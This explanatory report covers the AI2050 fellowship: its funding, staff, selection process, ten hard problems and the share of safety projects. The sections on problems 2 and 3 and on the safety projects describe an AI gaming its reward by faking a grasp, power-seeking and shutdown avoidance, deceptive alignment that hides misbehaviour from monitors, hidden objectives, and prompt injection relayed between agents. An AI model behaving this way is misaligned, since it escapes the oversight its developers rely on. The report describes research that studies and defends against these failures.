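# The AI2050 fellowship of Schmidt Sciences: who runs it and who it funds

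## What is AI2050, who runs it and how much does it pay?

AI2050 is a fellowship programme for researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on science and society. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy Schmidt fund the programme, and Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit the couple founded in 2024, runs it. Eric Schmidt co-chairs AI2050 with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The five cohorts from 2022 to 2026 include 127 fellows. Thirty are Senior Fellows, who are established researchers, and 97 are Early Career Fellows, mostly postdocs and professors who do not yet have tenure.

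The name AI2050 comes from a thought experiment. Schmidt Sciences asks its fellows to suppose that it is 2050 and "AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society", and then to explain what happened, including which problems people solved and which opportunities they took. The founders call this their motivating question. They turned it into a list of ten "hard problems", and every funded project must address at least one of them.

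The question is about what caused an assumed good outcome, and the causes could include many things, such as using AI to find new medicines or keeping AI systems from escaping human control. AI2050 is therefore broader than a fund for AI safety (research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm), though safety was part of its purpose from the start.

### The launch, and the move to Schmidt Sciences

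The programme began in February 2022 at Schmidt Futures, then the Schmidts' philanthropic organisation. Schmidt Futures announced at the launch that the couple would commit $125 million over five years. The money would support researchers anywhere in the world, at any career stage, whose work was ambitious, often interdisciplinary and "typically hard to fund". Wendy Schmidt said the couple hoped to invest in people who, like them, were both optimistic and cautious about AI.

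Schmidt Futures named two publications as origins of the idea, one from each co-chair. Schmidt had written the bestseller *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher. Manyika was editing an issue on AI and society of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, due out that April. Schmidt Futures invited the *Daedalus* contributors, along with those who had helped to draw up the list of hard problems, to join a group of experts it was setting up to help the programme find and support good work.

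AI2050 was one of several gifts the Schmidts made in AI. In October 2021 the couple had formed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. Two months later they set up a programme at Yale on AI and national power. When Schmidt Futures (2022) named the first Early Career Fellows in November 2022, it said its wider efforts to support people working with AI and similar tools totalled $400 million.

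AI2050 moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences midway through the 2023 cohort. Schmidt Futures (2023) announced that year's seven Senior Fellows in October 2023, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the cohort's nineteen Early Career Fellows on 4 March 2024. Schmidt Sciences, whose president was Stuart Feldman, described itself as a new charitable organisation that had grown out of the core science work at Schmidt Futures over the previous five years. AI2050 became part of its institute for AI and advanced computing, which also supports fundamental AI research and the use of AI in other sciences.

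Little else seems to have changed. The co-chairs, the motivating question, the list of hard problems and the $125 million pledge all stayed the same. The most an Early Career Fellow could receive was also the same in March 2024 as in November 2022.

### Who runs it

Schmidt and Manyika conceived AI2050 together and have co-chaired it ever since. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) still listed both as co-chairs on 30 October 2026.

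Schmidt led Google from 2001 to 2011. According to his official biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Schmidt*, he was later technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, from 2018 to 2020. He also chaired the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021, shortly before AI2050 began. Manyika had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. In December 2024 Schmidt Sciences (2024) listed him as a senior vice president at Google, so one of the two heads of this charitable programme also has a senior job at a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems.

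A small staff works under the co-chairs. In July 2026, Schmidt Sciences listed Mark Greaves as executive director, Ryan Gajarawala as associate, Megan Wilmot as manager of delivery and grantee affairs, and Mike Belinsky as adviser on the programme's team page.

Greaves came to philanthropy from government research. According to his official biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, he directed programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software agents, logistics and the semantic web (an effort to make web data readable by machines). He then led research teams at Vulcan, the company that managed the assets of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. His last job before the Schmidts hired him was in the national security directorate of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, where he created and managed large AI research programmes. One of his projects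 used data analytics and AI to detect nuclear proliferation, according to PNNL. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Stanford.

In the autumn of 2024 his title was executive director of AI2050. It later became executive director of AI and Advanced Computing, the institute that houses AI2050 and several other programmes.

It is not quite clear whether he still holds that wider post. Schmidt Sciences' general staff list included him in February 2026 but no longer did by May. The organisation lists its leadership separately, so he may have moved to that list, and the AI2050 team page still listed him as executive director two months later.

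Gajarawala appears to handle the daily work, though his title is associate. According to his Schmidt Sciences biography, *Ryan Gajarawala*, as of August 2026, he "runs the AI2050 initiative" and leads its strategy, execution and selection of fellows. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at Harvard and has worked on cloud computing at Microsoft and on climate-related AI projects. He was not on the staff list in February 2026 but was by May. He also helps with AI Safety Science, a separate Schmidt Sciences programme.

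Belinsky is also director of AI and Advanced Computing, and Wilmot is also the institute's manager of delivery. So none of the four seems to work only for AI2050, which affects how much of the $125 million could plausibly go to running the programme.

### How much money

Schmidt Futures gave no funding figure for the five Senior Fellows it named at the launch. Figures are available for every later group, and nearly all are maximums. Schmidt Futures set aside up to $4 million for the fifteen Early Career Fellows of 2022 and up to $7 million for the Senior Fellows of 2023. The 2023 Early Career Fellows could receive up to $5.5 million in total, according to Schmidt Sciences.

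From 2024 on, the figures are totals for each cohort. Schmidt Sciences promised the 25 fellows of 2024 up to $12 million. The 2025 cohort was to receive more than $18 million (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*, 2025), and the 2026 cohort is to receive up to $16 million (Kohlhaas, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, 2026).

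| Cohort | Announced | Fellows | Sum announced | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, senior | February 2022 | 5 | none given | not stated |
| 2022, early career | November 2022 | 15 | up to $4 million | 2 years |
| 2023, senior | October 2023 | 7 | up to $7 million | 2 years |
| 2023, early career | March 2024 | 19 | up to $5.5 million | 2 years |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 5 senior, 20 early career | up to $12 million | 2 years |
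| 2025 | 2025 | 7 senior, 21 early career | more than $18 million | 3 years |
| 2026 | October 2026 | 6 senior, 22 early career | up to $16 million | 3 years |
| All | | 127 | about $62.5 million | |

The announced awards total almost exactly half of the $125 million pledge, even though the five years end in February 2027 and each has already had a cohort. Spread evenly, the pledge would have provided $25 million a year, but the largest cohort so far, in 2025, received about $18 million.

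The first five Senior Fellows account for a little of the gap. If they received $1 million each, the average amount the 2023 Senior Fellows could receive, the total rises to $67.5 million, or 54% of the pledge.

The headline figures leave out some spending. The 2023 Senior Fellows could apply for further support as their research developed, and the 2024 Senior Fellows could apply for extra money for joint projects. Kohlhaas notes that the 2026 fellows may receive additional funding for collaborations and computing. Salaries and the fellows' annual meeting also cost money. The pledge may well also cover the research that Schmidt Sciences says comes from the initiative itself and from collaborations with "leading groups".

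After the allowance for the first Senior Fellows, $57.5 million remains. For all this to come to that much, it would have to average about $450,000 for each of the 127 fellows, on top of the award. Staff and meetings would account for little of it, since even at a generous $2 million a year (a guess, not a published figure) they would total $10 million over the five years. So either the collaboration and computing grants are very large, or the Schmidts have spent more slowly than they said they would. The second seems more likely, but only an account of actual spending could settle it.

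The usual number of awards also suggests that fellowships alone were never going to use up the pledge. In a normal year the programme reserves five senior and fifteen early career awards, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, though it often gives more. At roughly the 2023 rates of $1 million and $300,000 apiece, such a year costs $9.5 million, and five cost $47.5 million. At the launch, the founders may have had larger awards or other kinds of spending in mind, or they may have picked the figure before working out the details.

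The timing of payments also complicates the comparison. The 2025 and 2026 cohorts share about $34 million in three-year awards, which will run well past February 2027. Unless Schmidt Sciences pays its fellows up front, some of that money will reach them only after the five years are over.

Schmidt Sciences also offers a more generous fellowship than AI2050. In September 2026, it committed up to $20 million to eight researchers it calls Polymaths, according to its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*. That is up to $2.5 million each, compared with an average of about $570,000 for an AI2050 fellow of the same year.

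### What one fellow receives

Candidates come from a closed nomination process, so nobody can apply for an award. Fellows receive money for a specific project, and Schmidt Sciences expects the results to be public and open-source. Early Career Fellows also get other help, such as introductions to people who could use their research.

Awards lasted two years at first. *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li* (Peltz, 2023) gives that length for the 2023 Senior Fellows, and awards for both kinds of fellow lasted two years in 2024. Since 2025, both have lasted three years.

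An Early Career Fellow in the first two cohorts could receive up to $300,000, but not everyone can have received the full amount in either year. The 15 fellows in 2022 shared at most $4 million, or about $267,000 each on average, and the 19 in 2023 shared at most $5.5 million, or about $289,000 each.

The Early Career award has no published maximum for later years, but the cohort totals allow a rough estimate. One figure for a 2026 senior award is public. David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of Virginia, has $1 million over three years, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026). If the other five Senior Fellows receive the same amount, the senior awards take up $6 million of the $16 million total, leaving $10 million for 22 Early Career Fellows, or about $455,000 each.

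This estimate depends on Danks's award being typical. The junior average would fall to $400,000 if the senior awards averaged $1.2 million, and rise to about $510,000 if they averaged $800,000. The true averages may also be lower because the $16 million is a maximum. The fellows are "eligible to receive" up to that amount, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* (2026).

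The same calculation for 2024 gives $350,000 for each Early Career Fellow, more than the old maximum for an award of the same length. Either Schmidt Sciences had raised the Early Career award by then or it was paying its Senior Fellows more than $1 million each. For 2025, the calculation gives about $524,000 for each Early Career Fellow.

An award of $455,000 over three years comes to about $152,000 a year, close to the $150,000 a year under the old maximum of $300,000 over two years. The longer award seems to have given junior researchers an extra year at much the same rate. If Danks's award is typical, a Senior Fellow of 2026 has about a third less to spend each year than one of 2023 could have had, because $1 million is spread over three years ($333,000 a year) instead of two ($500,000 a year).

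Announced funding averaged about $240,000 per fellow per year for the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, $214,000 for 2025 and $190,000 for 2026. Schmidt Sciences now supports slightly more fellows for longer, but gives each of them less per year on average.

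## How are fellows chosen, and which problems must they work on?

AI2050 takes no applications. Candidates must be nominated, and only people the programme has invited can nominate them. At the launch, Schmidt Futures promised to share more about its approach to nominations "in the coming months". Schmidt Sciences now describes that approach on the programme's fellows page in only one sentence for each fellowship.

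The fullest public account of the later steps is a Schmidt Sciences job advertisement, *Associate, AI2050*, for the person who manages the selection. The associate and the director of the AI institute first assess the candidates and their proposals internally, so nominees must write a research proposal at some point, though it isn't clear whether this comes before or after a first cut. The two also carry out "diligence", which in grant-making usually means checking a candidate's background and institution, but Schmidt Sciences doesn't say what it checks. Experts then review the candidates, and once an award is approved, the associate and a grants manager set it up. The advertisement lists the steps in this order, but they may overlap in practice.

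The associate job required two to four years of experience, and expertise in at least one of the hard problems. That is fairly junior, so the director and the expert reviewers presumably make most of the scientific judgements. The associate also coordinates a "review committee", whose stated role is to evaluate new directions for the programme. It is unclear whether its members also judge candidates.

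Schmidt Sciences chooses Senior Fellows for their past contributions to their field. Early Career Fellows are meant to be postdocs or researchers without tenure, but the programme applies this rule loosely. Dan Hendrycks (2023) and Adam Gleave (2025) became Early Career Fellows while running nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI respectively.

Schmidt Sciences says it exceeds the usual five senior and fifteen early career places when the pool of candidates is extraordinary. It has chosen more than fifteen early career fellows in every year since 2022, so fifteen now looks more like a minimum.

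The programme has not made public who the nominators are, how many people they put forward, who reviews the proposals, how reviewers score them or who makes the final decision. The group of experts that Schmidt Futures set up at the launch would be an obvious source of nominations, but that is a guess. Without the number of nominees, outsiders cannot work out the rejection rate.

### Is closed nomination a good idea?

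The main objection to nomination is that nominators can only name people they have heard of, so a strong researcher at a little-known university cannot be considered, however good the project. Other programmes with the Schmidt name take applications. Postdocs can apply for a fellowship in AI and science at San Diego with a research statement and a faculty sponsor, according to UC San Diego's *The Eric & Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship*. The University of Oxford's *How to apply* gives the eligibility rules and assessment criteria for a programme for academics in Africa and India.

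The results so far fit the objection. Of the 99 fellows named up to 2025, 43 now work at six universities: MIT (12), Stanford (9), Berkeley and Toronto (6 each), and Carnegie Mellon and Oxford (5 each). One fellow works in Africa and none in Latin America, though Schmidt Futures said at the launch that fellows would come from both. But this is weak evidence of favouritism, because those six universities employ many of the world's leading AI researchers and would probably do well in an open competition too.

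Closed nomination can also cause confusion about who has received an award, which is less likely when candidates apply themselves. In the week of the launch, VentureBeat described Rediet Abebe, a Berkeley professor, as one of the first recipients. Abebe said she had not received an award and asked the programme to remove her name from consideration.

However, a closed process wastes less of researchers' time. Suppose an open call for 22 places drew 1,000 applicants, and each spent a week applying (the last two figures are invented). They would spend about twenty working years in total, nearly all of it on failed applications. Reading the applications would also be a lot of work for AI2050's small staff.

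The other argument is that Schmidt Sciences wants to support research that is "risky, and hard to fund through traditional means", and a committee that has to rank hundreds of applications against published criteria may well prefer safe projects that already have results. A funder that answers to nobody can support projects that are unlikely to succeed. However, this is an argument for giving the judges discretion, which they could also have with open applications.

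The argument about wasted time is stronger, but a one-page first round would address much of it. Neither argument justifies keeping the number of nominees private.

### The list and its best guide

A nominee's project must address at least one of the ten problems in Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*. He drew on research that he and Schmidt had been involved in and on conversations with people who build AI or study its effects. He wrote each problem in the past tense, as if it were 2050 and people had already solved it. Solving a problem here includes making dramatic advances on it or staying well ahead of it as AI changes, which suits problems like computer security that nobody ever finishes solving.

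The most detailed guide to the list is *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the research on each problem. It is not independent of the programme, since a Schmidt fund paid for part of the work and Schmidt and Manyika supplied the list. Its acknowledgements include Mike Belinsky, AI2050's adviser, and four of the programme's 2022 Early Career Fellows. Still, the review criticises the case for funding one of the ten problems. It covers research only up to January 2023, with a few later additions, so much of what it reports about the abilities of AI is out of date, though its explanations of the problems are less so.

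### Capabilities (problems 1 to 3)

Problem 1 is to overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI and build more powerful systems, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Manyika's examples include causal reasoning, the ability to devise new scientific theories, and new kinds of computing hardware.

Problem 2 is the reliability and security of AI as people use it. It covers biased or false outputs, leaks of private data, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Leech and colleagues describe it as being about how a system performs at its worst, whereas problem 1 is about how it performs on average or at its best. Systems commonly fail because developers train them on past data and then use them in the present. As new cases become less like the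 old ones, a system makes more mistakes, often without becoming less confident. Researchers can attack a system to find its weak points, train it to recognise unfamiliar cases and stop, or try to prove mathematically that it meets a specification.

Problem 3 is controlling and aligning increasingly capable AI, and eventually AGI. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals people intend.

Problems 2 and 3 both involve AI doing something its makers did not want, but for different reasons. Leech and colleagues associate problem 2 with incompetent systems and problem 3 with competent ones. Two of their examples show the difference:

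- Michigan used a system to catch welfare fraud, and 93% of its accusations turned out to be false. The goal was the right one, but the system was very bad at it. (The review mentions this case under problem 7, but it is a clear failure of reliability.)
- In 2017, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched from a fixed viewpoint. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and was easier to learn. It did well at what the training rewarded, but that was not what its trainers wanted.

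Making AI more competent tends to help with problem 2, because a better fraud detector would have accused fewer innocent people. But it can make problem 3 worse. A more competent robot, for example, might have faked the grasp more convincingly.

A second camera might have fixed the robot, but people cannot foresee every loophole, and a capable system may find ones they missed. A system may also pursue goals that nobody gave it. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system that plans well may seek power even when its final aim is harmless.

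Leech and colleagues see deceptive alignment as perhaps the greatest risk. In this scenario, a system learns to recognise when people are monitoring it and hides its bad behaviour. The usual training method, in which people reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, cannot easily rule this out because it selects for systems that look safe. Heavier penalties may only select for systems that wait longer before misbehaving. This problem overlaps somewhat with problem 2, since one can also see alignment as a kind of reliability, in which the system has to keep to the right goals in situations it has never met.

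### Impact (problems 4 to 6)

Problem 4 is to use AI for major advances in areas such as health, climate, mathematics and space exploration. Leech and colleagues found that AI had helped most in fields with plenty of data, strong theory and stable conditions.

Problem 5 is the economy: jobs, competition, ownership of creative work, and how to share the gains with countries and people who are not leading in AI. Much of the difficulty is in forecasting these effects. A well-known estimate of which jobs machines could take over put the risk for visual artists at 4%, about a decade before image generators arrived.

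Problem 6 is access, meaning who can take part in developing AI and who can use it. The share of large-scale AI systems that ran for academic purposes fell from about 70% in 2000 to about 15% in 2020, according to research the review cites. Because AI2050 funds university researchers, it addresses this problem to some degree whatever its fellows study.

### Responsibility (problems 7 and 8)

Problem 7 is how to research and introduce AI responsibly in different cultures and settings, including when to publish a model or make it open-source. By one count, governments, companies and others have written 84 sets of principles for this, but Leech and colleagues note that most have no means of enforcement and no technical plan.

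Problem 8 covers the misuse of AI and how states, companies and other powerful groups compete and coordinate. Manyika's examples include autonomous weapons, verifiable treaties, races in which developers neglect safety, and "stably governing the emergence of AGI".

Problem 8 would remain even if researchers solved problems 2 and 3, because a reliable, aligned system does what its user intends, and the user may intend a cyberattack. Racing is a separate difficulty. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down and test more, but one that slows down alone loses ground. Leech and colleagues call the geopolitical side of this a collective action problem, because no single party can fix it by changing its own behaviour.

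They also think "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition, since most of the abilities that countries are pursuing are not purely military and AI, unlike weapons, raises productivity. They see a contest in which the winner takes most of the gains and early success makes later success easier. If they are right, countries may find it harder to agree on restraint in AI than in weapons, because holding back may also mean giving up economic growth.

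AI could help with one part of this. According to the review, better information-gathering is the only effect of AI on international order likely to reduce tension, for instance by helping states check what rivals say about their own capabilities. Any verifiable treaty would depend on such checks.

### Co-evolve (problems 9 and 10)

Problem 9 is whether governments, schools and other institutions can adapt fast enough. Regulators have to write rules before they understand what a technology will do, because the harm may already have happened by the time they understand it.

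Problem 10 is what it means to be human in the age of AI. Manyika takes it from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought people's permanent problem would be how to live well once they no longer had to worry about money. Chess offers some reason for optimism. When Leech and colleagues wrote, computers had been better at chess than any human for 25 years, yet games between people still drew a far larger audience than games between machines.

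### A list from 2023

Schmidt Futures said at the launch that it would update the list of problems "often". In August 2026 the list was still dated June 2023. That version may have been more ambitious than the original, because its problem 1 mentions AGI and the wording in the 2024 review does not. But the reviewers may have shortened the text.

AI has changed a great deal since then, for example in mathematics. One advance Leech and colleagues could cite was a new algorithm for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which worked only in a very limited range of cases. In 2026 AI systems produced major new mathematical results, and in October the Simons Foundation (2026) launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field.

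The ten problems are broad enough that none is obsolete, but AI has begun to do some of the things given as examples under problem 1, such as generating new knowledge, with little help from fellowship programmes.

### Should one programme fund both safety and more powerful AI?

Two of the three safety problems fall under the same heading, Capabilities, as the aim of building more powerful AI. Manyika sums up that heading as developing "more capable and more general AI, that is useful, safe and earns public trust". This can make it hard to tell what a fellow is working on. AI2050's *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, the profile of a 2026 fellow, gives his hard problem as "Responsibility", which is a heading, not one of the ten problems. If other profiles do the same, "Capabilities" could mean that a fellow is making AI more powerful or making it safer.

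The programme makes this pairing because a good 2050 needs both the benefits of AI and protection from its dangers. Mark Greaves, the executive director, said in 2023 that the programme's motivating question was how to realise AI's most beneficial aspects "while simultaneously mitigating its potentially harmful and destabilizing effects", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gillian Hadfield named one of seven AI2050 senior fellows by Schmidt Futures*.

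This side also has a good practical argument. Hospitals will get little from AI they cannot trust, and Leech and colleagues call low reliability a general obstacle to using AI. They also think that aligning today's systems is plausibly the best way for researchers to practice aligning stronger ones. However, this argument mainly supports funding safety alongside applications, and gives less support to funding more powerful AI.

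The objection, from the same review, is that an entire industry and a large academic field already work on problem 1, so extra money there may achieve less than it would on the other problems, which have less funding and fewer researchers. Worse, work on problems 1 and 4, which Leech and colleagues call "the accelerator pedal", speeds up progress in capabilities and leaves society less time to prepare.

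The point about lost time matters less for a fund this small. AI2050's announced awards average about $12.5 million a year. By the review's figures, worldwide private investment in AI and US public spending on it totaled about $108 billion in 2023, more than 8,000 times as much. AI2050 is unlikely to speed AI up noticeably unless a fellow has an idea that the whole industry adopts.

The point about where money does most good is harder to answer, because $1 million adds almost nothing to what companies spend on capabilities but could pay for a substantial project in a neglected area of safety. AI2050 could reply that it looks for work that is hard to fund, and that some research under problem 1 is unattractive to companies. It could add that the Schmidts also fund safety research through Trustworthy AI, a Schmidt Sciences programme that studies the safety of systems built on large language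 models. The first reply depends on which projects AI2050 picks. The second suggests that the pairing takes less away from safety research overall, but it does not show that problem 1 needs philanthropic money.

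## Who has been funded, and how much of the work is on safety?

The table lists the number of senior and early career awards in each of the five cohorts, along with a few of the Early Career Fellows.

| Cohort | Senior Fellows | Early Career Fellows include |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (5 + 15) | Erik Brynjolfsson, Percy Liang, Daniela Rus, Stuart Russell, John Tasioulas | Connor Coley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jennifer Ngadiuba, Aditi Raghunathan |
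| 2023 (7 + 19) | Anima Anandkumar, Kelly Chibale, Stephanie Dinkins, Gillian Hadfield, Fei-Fei Li, Tobias Rees, Josh Tenenbaum | Jeffrey Ding, Chelsea Finn, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt |
| 2024 (5 + 20) | David Autor, Yejin Choi, Carla Gomes, Roger Grosse, Michael Wooldridge | Sara Beery, Tim Dettmers, David Rolnick, Eric Wong |
| 2025 (7 + 21) | Alán Aspuru-Guzik, Surya Ganguli, Shirley Ho, Sheila McIlraith, Dawn Song, Philip Torr, Luke Zettlemoyer | Tri Dao, Adam Gleave, Natasha Jaques, Melanie Weber |
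| 2026 (6 + 22) | Francis Bach, David Danks, Sendhil Mullainathan, Bernhard Schölkopf and two others | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Andrea Bajcsy, Chris Maddison |

### Fields and places

The Senior Fellows alone cover a wide range of subjects. Brynjolfsson and Autor are economists, and Autor studies how AI will affect jobs and incomes. Tasioulas and Danks are philosophers, Dinkins is an artist, and Chibale works on drug discovery in Africa. By the end of 2024 the fellows came from fifteen academic disciplines, according to Schmidt Sciences, and their projects included work on particle physics, household chores and reducing maternal mortality.

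Many fellows use AI to do science. Mullainathan wants to turn patterns AI can detect into theories people can test. Maddison is working on the shortage of data in drug discovery. Weber is designing models with the geometry of physical laws built in, so that they need less data and computing power, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025). At least two Senior Fellows have close ties to climate research. Gomes directs an institute for computational sustainability at Cornell, and Aspuru-Guzik co-directs a Canadian research programme on decarbonisation, according to the University of Toronto (2025).

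The fellows are less varied in where they work. Of the 99 on Schmidt Sciences' list up to 2025, at least 70 have posts in the United States, ten in Britain and eight in Canada. Switzerland and India have three each, Singapore has two, and Germany and South Africa have one each. The number of institutions has also grown slowly. Schmidt Sciences counted 71 fellows at 37 institutions in 2024 and 99 fellows at 42 institutions a year later.

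The 2026 cohort added several people in continental Europe. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, has six members in the cohort, from four countries. Three of them work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, which had only one fellow before.

### How many projects are about safety?

The "hard problem" label on each fellow's profile is not a reliable way to count safety projects, because AI2050 does not apply the labels consistently. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* gives the label as "Alignment", which is narrower than any of the list's four headings. The label in Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* is "Capabilities", although Russell is trying to build AI that is provably safe. The programme also assigns his project to problem 1, which is about making AI more powerful. A count based on labels or problem numbers would therefore miss one of the best-known safety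 researchers in the programme.

It is better to classify projects by their stated aims. A project counts as safety work here if it falls under problem 2 or 3 and mainly aims to prevent failures, attacks or loss of control. Projects on fairness, or on whose values AI should reflect, are borderline because they overlap with problems 2 and 3 but are not mainly meant to prevent serious harm.

Seventeen projects can serve as a sample: all five senior projects from 2024, which Schmidt Sciences summarised when it announced them, and twelve from 2026 that the programme or the fellows' institutions have described.

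| Category | Projects |
|---|---|
| Safety (6) | Grosse (rare failures), Bach (auditing AI actions), Abdelnabi (trust between AI agents), Andriushchenko (measuring capabilities and risks), Bajcsy (safer robots), Daniel Fried (checkable commitments between AI agents) |
| Borderline (3) | Choi (AI that reflects several value systems), Danks (how AI changes human values), Juan Carlos Perdomo (fair allocation of public services) |
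| Other (8) | Autor (jobs and income), Gomes (reasoning for scientific discovery), Wooldridge (agents that plan and cooperate), Mullainathan (testable theories), Schölkopf (models of cause and effect), Akari Asai (agents for scientists), Alex Damian (effective training), Maddison (drug discovery) |

Six of the 17 projects (35%) are on safety. Including the borderline cases would raise this to nine (53%). Danks was the hardest to place. He describes his work as alignment research, but he studies what happens when people shape AI around their values and the AI then changes those values, which is closer to problem 10, on what it means to be human.

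Even if this sample of 17 projects were random, the true share of safety projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. The sample is not random, because most of the projects come from 2026, which may have had more safety work than earlier years.

A count of individual fellows gives a lower figure. Ten definitely have safety projects: the six in the table, plus Russell, Steinhardt, Hendrycks and Gleave. At least nine more are best known for research on safety or security:

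- Hadfield-Menell works on alignment.
- Raghunathan, Wong and Huan Zhang work on robustness, which means making models hold up under unusual or hostile inputs.
- Song, Nicolas Papernot, Chaowei Xiao and Florian Tramèr work on the security and privacy of AI systems.
- Christian Schroeder de Witt works on security among groups of AI agents.

That makes 19 of 127, or 15%. The count is probably too low because it leaves out less well-known people who work on safety, although some of the nine may have used their awards for something else.

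A reasonable range for the share of the work on safety is therefore 15% to 35%, and a quarter seems a fair single guess. Many of the remaining projects are on medicine, economics or ethics rather than on making AI more powerful.

### What the safety projects do

Russell's project is the most radical, because he hopes to replace the technology behind today's leading AI systems. Those systems are neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data and store what they learn in billions of numbers that people cannot easily read. Russell prefers probabilistic programming, in which a program sets out how causes lead to effects and how likely each step is. A medical program might include the chance that a patient has flu and the chance that flu causes a fever. Given a patient with a fever, the computer works backwards to the probability of flu.

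Because the knowledge is in a readable program, people can inspect it and may be able to prove mathematically that the system will stay within certain limits. Russell also thinks the approach could be more capable. He argues that an AI system would have to know physics to invent a gravitational-wave detector, since it could not learn to do so from billions of examples. But someone, or some other program, has to write all this knowledge down, and working backwards can take enormous amounts of computing when there are many possible causes.

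In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* series, Russell said he wanted to "redirect efforts away from the gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" that big technology companies were building. Those companies still rely on large neural networks. But his project was always a bet on an alternative, which a charity can justify more easily than a company can.

Steinhardt and Hendrycks, both 2023 fellows, are trying to understand existing neural networks. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* profile of him, Steinhardt suggests feeding an AI system's conversations into a language model, which can look for patterns "that perhaps shouldn't be there". No person could read millions of conversations, so some automation is hard to avoid, but the model doing the checking may have the same blind spots as the one it checks.

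Hendrycks's project develops representation engineering, which Schmidt Sciences describes in its *Community Perspective* profile of him as breaking AI systems into parts that are easier to control and reprogram. Researchers typically give a model pairs of contrasting instructions, such as to tell the truth and to lie, and record its internal activity each time. The average difference between the recordings gives a pattern that roughly corresponds to honesty. They can then check for this pattern as the model answers new questions, or strengthen it to make the model more honest. However, the pattern may partly reflect other differences between the instructions, such as their wording, and strengthening it can make the model worse at other tasks.

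Grosse, a 2024 Senior Fellow who also works on Anthropic's alignment team, is studying failures that are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of making a model do something dangerous. A company that runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but should expect about 100 failures if customers then send 100 million queries. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure beforehand, the company would need to run about three million tests.

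Even if 10,000 tests produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, 100 million queries would produce about 30,000 failures.

Grosse wants methods that either find such behaviour or put an upper limit on its probability. A standard statistical approach, which he may or may not use, is to make the rare event more common on purpose and then correct for this. If testers choose queries that make the failure 1,000 times as likely, it should appear about ten times in 10,000 tests, and they can divide the rate they see by 1,000 to estimate the original rate. But they have to know how much more likely they made the failure, which is difficult if nobody has seen it.

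The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Grosse wants to cover behaviours such as carrying out "malign plans", but a model with such a plan might wait until testing ended. The other half of his project aims to work out what each stage of training has changed in a model, which could reveal a problem before the model acts on it. Both halves are meant to support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

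Gleave is working on hidden behaviour in AI models. His team will first build models with hidden objectives and then develop tools to find and remove those objectives, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). Because the team will know which objectives it hid, it can measure how often the tools find them. The tools are meant to work on hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted as well as on behaviour that training has produced by accident. The main doubt is whether they will carry over from planted behaviour to accidental behaviour, since objectives that arise by accident may look quite different inside a model.

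Much of the 2026 safety work is about AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. Bach plans an external auditing layer, a separate system that checks an agent's behaviour against written safety rules. It would assess whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the agent needs more information or should leave the decision to someone else. Because the layer checks behaviour, nobody would need to understand how the agent works internally, but it could only enforce rules that people have thought to write down.

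Abdelnabi's project deals with agents that trust each other too much. For example, an agent that reads web pages might pick up a hidden instruction from an attacker and pass it to a second agent with access to the user's email. If the second agent trusts the first and follows the instruction, the attacker can exploit that access without contacting the second agent directly. Abdelnabi plans several layers of defence, including limits built into the system's design, and training that helps agents reason about whom to trust.

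Kohlhaas describes two related projects at Carnegie Mellon. Fried is looking for a way to let agents check each other's commitments so that people can also follow the checks. Bajcsy works on robots trained on huge datasets that outsiders cannot see, and wants the robots to predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help when they need it.

### What has come of the awards?

Russell's profile gives the clearest record of results, listing five papers from his project. One improves a method of computing answers from probabilistic programs. Another presents evidence that a neural network trained to play chess looks ahead at future moves. The chess paper studies the kind of system the project was meant to replace, although that may well be useful for safety too.

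The best-known organisation connected with the safety fellows is Transluce, a nonprofit that Steinhardt co-founded to develop technology for understanding AI systems. In November 2026 OpenAI named Transluce one of four embedded assessors, outside organisations that examine OpenAI's work under agreements with the company. The assessors publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

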